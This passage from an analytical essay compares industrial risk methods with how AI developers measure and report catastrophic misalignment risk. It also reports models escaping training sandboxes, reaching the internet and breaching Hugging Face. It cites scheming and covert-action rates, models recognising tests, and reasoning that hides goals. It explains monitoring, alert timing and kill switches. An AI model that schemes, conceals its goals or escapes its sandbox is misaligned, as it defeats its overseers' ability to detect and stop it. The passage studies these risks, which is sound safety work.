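The company buys the upgrade against attacks, which brings the total down to the limit. But the figure of 9 for attacks is right only if a hostile AI would always find and use the strongest attack. If it would rarely do so, and the realistic figure is 1, this upgrade prevents about half a catastrophe in a million years, while the other upgrade would have prevented three.

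The total of 15 adds a worst-case figure in the attack row to estimates in the accident rows that could be ten times too low, so it is neither a forecast nor an upper limit. The company could instead keep one total of best estimates and another of upper limits. It would compare the upper limits with its budget if it wanted to be cautious, and use the best estimates to choose between upgrades. A best estimate for the attack row would require a view of what a hostile AI is likely to do, as well as what it could do.

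There are at least four ways to use a safety score in spite of these problems, and each leaves a different question open.

### A separate budget for attacks

The analyst can leave the accident budget alone and set a second limit that applies only if an attack occurs. For example, the limit could require that the chance of a catastrophe within a year be no more than 0.02 if the AI is hostile. Security analysts already have methods that assess the likelihood of an attack separately from what would happen if one occurred. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, assess a site's vulnerability in one phase and the likelihood of a threat in the next. An analyst who stopped after the first phase would have a conditional result much like a safety score.

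The best objection is that the second limit implies a probability of hostility that the company may never have discussed. A company that accepts one catastrophe in 100,000 years, and also accepts a 0.02 probability of one given a hostile AI, is acting as if the probability of hostility were at most 1 in 2,000.

Separate budgets for attacks and accidents also provide no common measure for weighing one risk against the other. Kolb and colleagues use the example of a door that keeps burglars out when locked but traps people inside during a fire. Locking it lowers the risk from attacks and raises the risk from accidents, so the owner needs a common measure to decide whether to lock it.

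If a company publishes both limits, anyone can divide one by the other to find the hidden probability. A reader who thinks hostility is more likely than 1 in 2,000 then knows that the second limit is too loose. The conflict between preventing attacks and preventing accidents is harder to resolve. Sometimes a better design removes it, such as a fire door that opens only from the inside. Otherwise, the owner has to weigh attacks against accidents, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely an attack is.

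### A stated probability of hostility

The analyst can instead assign a value to h, multiply, and add the result to the accident rows. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for a Spanish company with 60 staff and 90 computers. Its single one-year calculation covers fires, computer viruses, and a competitor who might try to take down the company's online service. Fires and viruses occur at random. The paper uses adversarial risk analysis for the competitor, so the probability of an attack depends on the safeguards the company has chosen.

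However, the probability may have no evidence to support it. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) favour stating such probabilities, partly because planning for the most damaging opponent leads to "pessimistic and expensive solutions". But they also say that the probability of each action by the opponent is the hardest input to obtain in practice. It is even harder to obtain for a hostile AI than for a competitor who wants customers.

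An analyst is in a much better position when there are records of past attacks. According to a comparison in Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 per person, a conventional limit for acceptable risk. That puts the existing risk at about 1 in 3.5 million. Deliberate attack can enter a conventional risk budget here because governments count the victims, but they have no such count for hostile AI.

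Multiplying can also give wrong results when the inputs are related. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula that many security agencies use, partly because it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is far more capable than it seems.

| | Probability of hostility | Failure probability if hostile | Product |
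|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it seems (90%) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Far more capable (10%) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.0011 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.000023, but the average of the products is 0.0002, almost nine times as high, because the model most likely to be hostile is also the hardest to stop.

A worst-case score is an advantage here because multiplying the average probability of hostility by the worst failure probability does not underestimate the risk, however the two inputs are related. The developer's result would be 0.0011 × 0.2 = 0.00022, which is slightly too high.

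The developer will act on some probability anyway, as Ezell and colleagues said of officials, and deploying a model with a score of 0.98 under this budget implies a probability of at most 1 in 2,000. If the developer states that number, people who think the probability is 1 in 3,000 and people who think it is 1 in 10,000 can see that they agree about the decision. Someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 will disagree, but everyone will know what the disagreement is about. This is a good reason to state the number, but stating it doesn't make it any better founded, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that one of its inputs was a guess.

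### A range instead of a number

An analyst who doesn't trust any single value can enter a lowest and a highest one. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) describes credal networks, which replace each probability with a range because the data are too uncertain for a single figure. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the risk calculation thousands of times with newly drawn values for every input.

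For a hostile AI, the range of risk estimates may be too wide to use. Say h is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and m is between the 0.02 that a red team found and 0.5. The chance of a catastrophe in a year is then between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200. The budget of 1 in 100,000 is inside that range, so the developer can neither approve the model nor reject it.

Murray and colleagues believe their simulations can still support confident claims about the total, and for cyber crime they may be right. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, though he is only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past attacks to compare against. Murray and colleagues also note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI to start from. A reviewer would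 find it much harder to spot a false number in those scenarios.

A wide range can still show the developer what to study. In the example, uncertainty about hostility contributes a factor of 1,000 and uncertainty about the safeguards a factor of 25, so the developer should expect research on hostility to narrow the range more. Some ranges are also enough to decide whether the model meets the budget. If the developer could show that m is below 0.001, the model would meet it even at the highest value of h.

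A simulation can reasonably draw m from a distribution, because the developer doesn't know how bad the strongest attack is. Drawing the attack itself at random from a list would be a mistake, because a hostile AI would choose its attack.

### A pass mark against a specified threat

A regulator can also use the score without entering it in a risk calculation. For example, it might require a safety score of at least 0.98 against a red team with a specified size, budget, amount of time and knowledge of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into fixed standards of this kind where possible. Their example is an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. An inspector can test whether a system meets that standard without knowing how many crashes bad navigation causes.

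This approach doesn't require knowing how often attacks occur. It also doesn't require a complete list of attacks, because the specification defines which attackers count. However, a developer can pass without knowing the risk. The developer may also tune the safeguards to the attackers in the specification and not protect against others.

The limit could also loosen if regulators define it relative to existing models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when companies judge each model against a shifting baseline, total risk can rise undetected. If each generation were allowed to fail 20% more often than the one before, a failure probability of 0.02 would grow to more than 0.12 in ten generations.

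A fixed mark avoids the slippage, and a red team that keeps some of its attacks secret makes tuning harder. A pass mark also doesn't include an estimate of the unknown risk, whereas a yearly frequency built on a guessed probability of hostility looks like a measurement. A regulator can still base the mark on a risk budget by publishing the probability of hostility it assumes, such as 1 in 2,000 for a mark of 0.98. But the specification has to be updated as models improve, because a red team that could match last year's model may be much weaker than this year's. A score of 0.98 would then be easier to get and would be weaker evidence of safety.

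## What AI developers report in place of a failure probability

A regulator who sets a pass mark needs developers to publish something to compare with it. As of December 2026, no major AI developer appears to have published a probability that its safeguards as a whole would fail, or a yearly limit on the frequency of catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI have published miss rates for single detectors, test results for particular kinds of misbehaviour, response times, and qualitative judgements of overall risk.

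### Numbers for one part of the system

The miss rates for the check on Anthropic's coding agent are probably the closest thing to a published probability of failure on demand, but they cover only the classifier.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives another partial measure. Scheming is when a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing a different goal. As a proxy for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research used covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They then trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting.

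| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 33 times |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 times |

In a layer of protection analysis, training like this lowers the demand rate, not any layer's probability of failure on demand. The thirtyfold reduction is therefore not equivalent to the risk reduction factor of a SIL 1 safety function, although it is similar in size. The 0.4% is also an average over test scenarios, and most covert actions are far from catastrophic.

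OpenAI warns that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the training only taught o3 to recognise 97% of tests and behave well in them. It would still act covertly in 13% of the other 3%, which is 0.4% of all tests, and its rate outside tests would still be 13%. OpenAI reports nothing so extreme, but the 0.4% result doesn't rule it out.

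OpenAI assesses its system as a whole in words rather than with a number. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape them. OpenAI then judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

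The escape attempts could provide the raw data for a safety score. A process engineer would also want to know how often each layer fails and what the layers share.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI has been more exact about time. Under a rule it announced in August 2026, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

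This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an alert that nobody understands leads to a pause.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its AI model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the model's output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction to cut off access. The three time limits add up to just over an hour from when the monitoring detects something. By the standard that nuclear sites apply to alarms, the arrangement reliably protects only against attacks that need more than an hour after detection to succeed. An agent that needs ten more minutes could finish while the teams were still discussing the alert.

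Two cases suggest that an hour can be enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with the new safeguards. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

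Whether the September case was a success depends on what counts as failure. The alert came in time to investigate during the run, but too late to keep the model off the internet. Even if both cases count as successes, they rule out only failure probabilities above 78%, at 95% confidence. The replay is also weaker evidence than a new incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack being replayed.

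The 30-minute response time is also measured from an alert, so it doesn't cover attacks that the monitoring misses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals. OpenAI has given no miss rate for the monitoring system.

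If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests for model output, so the research stops. Process engineers would recognise this as good design, because the breakdown causes a spurious trip instead of a dangerous failure. But Control Room stops a particular job only when instructed to. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent performance results, and no count of the jobs stopped or of the false alerts that led to a stop. An engineer therefore can't estimate its PFD or spurious trip rate.

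### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

This shows that Anthropic considers the later model riskier, but not whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. "Low" could mean very different odds to different people, like the intelligence analysts' "serious possibility".

Words such as "very low" are even harder to compare with an industrial target. A chance of one in 1,000 is very low in ordinary speech, but a frequency of one in 1,000 per year is 10,000 times the limit that Chambers allowed for an explosion at the gasoline tank.

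Verbal ratings can't be added together. If five models each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about one in 200. If each model's risk is instead rated "very low", a reader can't tell whether the combined risk is "low" or still "very low".

The ratings have one advantage over a safety score, because a judgement of misalignment risk ought to account for how likely the model is to be hostile, which a safety score leaves out by design.

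Other commitments use similar language. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". In both cases the company decides what is sufficient or acceptable.

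OpenAI puts numbers on severity in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the framework's definition of a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. The definition does not include a yearly frequency, whereas the Health and Safety Executive's matrix pairs one with each range of deaths.

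### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Their example for an AI system begins with the claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, they place two hazardous events: the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and the model deceiving its developers about its aims. For each event, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control.

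A failure probability can be one piece of that evidence. For the fuel tank, a LOPA could support the claim that overflows are rare enough. The rest of the case would have to justify the LOPA's inputs, for instance by arguing that the list of initiating events is complete and that this site really tests its switch every year.

Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open where unacceptable risk begins. When Anthropic published its three sketches in 2024, it wrote that a safety case should ideally establish "a bound on the probability of catastrophe", but it declined to set a target because that would depend on information it did not yet have. It also gave no bounds for the sketches, because future research could lead to very different degrees of confidence in each step. It said that none of the sketches fully addressed the risk of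 sabotage.

OpenAI has made more progress on safety procedures than on quantifying risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

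The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and monitor runs live with high recall (a low miss rate). IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Neither OpenAI's introduction to the guidelines nor these accounts give a maximum probability of catastrophe. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

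The automatic pause fills a gap in the August rule, which depended on people to act. It may not help much when somebody acknowledges an alert and then misjudges it.

OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. Six weeks later, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case before it could run. It seems much more likely that the approved documents are well short of what a nuclear regulator would expect than that the company made very fast progress. Still, even if the documents are modest, somebody has the job of refusing approval.

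### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that most safety cases for AI begin when the model is finished, not that they lack a failure probability. Such a case amounts to saying that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash during tests. They want a safety case to start with choices about training data and continue until the developer retires the model.

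They also want a named owner for the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this by making the managers of a run responsible for its safety case, including in their performance reviews.

Feakins and colleagues are fairly relaxed about numbers. They say that both fields accept qualitative arguments and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably not work well for AI. In one of their examples, a developer can't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds further training because refusals are imperfect. The owner accepts the remaining risk, but the example doesn't include an estimate of it, so the owner would be accepting an unknown amount.

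They do think that standards like SILs would help, and that the safety levels AI developers already use may be a counterpart. But a SIL limits how often a safeguard may fail, which matters for a risk calculation, whereas the AI levels depend on what a model is capable of and which safeguards it therefore needs. The AI levels are more like the security levels for industrial control systems, which describe an attacker and give no probability.

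Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, because it lets an owner stop adding safeguards once the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. That test works only if the owner has a finite value for the harm and some idea of how much each safeguard lowers its probability. If the harm is infinite, cutting its probability by even one in a billion is worth an infinite amount, so no safeguard ever costs too much.

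They also reject two recommendations from Clymer and colleagues. The first is to turn safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. The second is to add risk cases, in which a third party argues that the system is unsafe. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history doesn't settle whether risk cases would be useful for AI, where an attack missing from the developer's list can be the largest part of the risk.

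thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks that following all of them would be a big improvement, but distrusts safety arguments that work by listing risks, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That happens to be the count an analyst needs for a demand rate.

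### Whether to publish a probability of catastrophe

People who want explicit bounds can point out that a claim that risk is "acceptable" is almost impossible to disprove. If a developer claims a probability below 0.1% for a deployment, as in the example threshold from Clymer and colleagues, a critic can check the argument for steps that don't support that figure. Numbers also help a developer decide what to work on. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this point about quantifying risks in general, but applies it to evaluations of what models can do.

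Publishing a failure probability risks false precision. A figure of 0.03% would look like a measurement, even though its most important input might be a guess about whether the model is hostile. Bridges and colleagues distrust very small calculated risks even for process plants, which have decades of equipment records, and no such records exist for hostile AI. A developer could also lower the figure by guessing more optimistically, and outsiders would have little evidence to dispute it.

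This is a good argument against a single figure for the whole risk, but a much weaker one against publishing the parts a developer can count, such as the number of known dangerous actions a monitor missed in testing or the number of false alerts. Those numbers have ordinary margins of error, and a developer can publish them with a description of the test.

A verbal rating such as "low" also rests on a guess. If a developer privately thinks the risk is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, publishing that range would be imprecise but honest, while "low" hides how wide it is. The main advantage of "low" is that nobody can mistakenly enter it on a LOPA worksheet as a failure probability.

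### Standards that nobody has written

Engineers at a fuel depot start from risk limits set by regulators and industry standards, rather than choosing their own. Feakins and colleagues call the lack of anything similar for AI one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI hopes standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards must be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

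The main number in OpenAI's own proposal for such standards measures capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company suggested in December that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

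Perplexity has problems even as a measure of capability. Pachocki acknowledges that values from different companies are hard to compare, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

In a SIL assessment, the analyst estimates the risk and then calculates how often the safeguard may fail. OpenAI's proposal would instead use a number to determine when a developer has to defend its safeguards, and the standard for passing would still be "adequate". For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. A standards body could turn those criteria into a maximum miss rate against a specified red team, but OpenAI has left open who would enforce the thresholds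 and what role governments would have.
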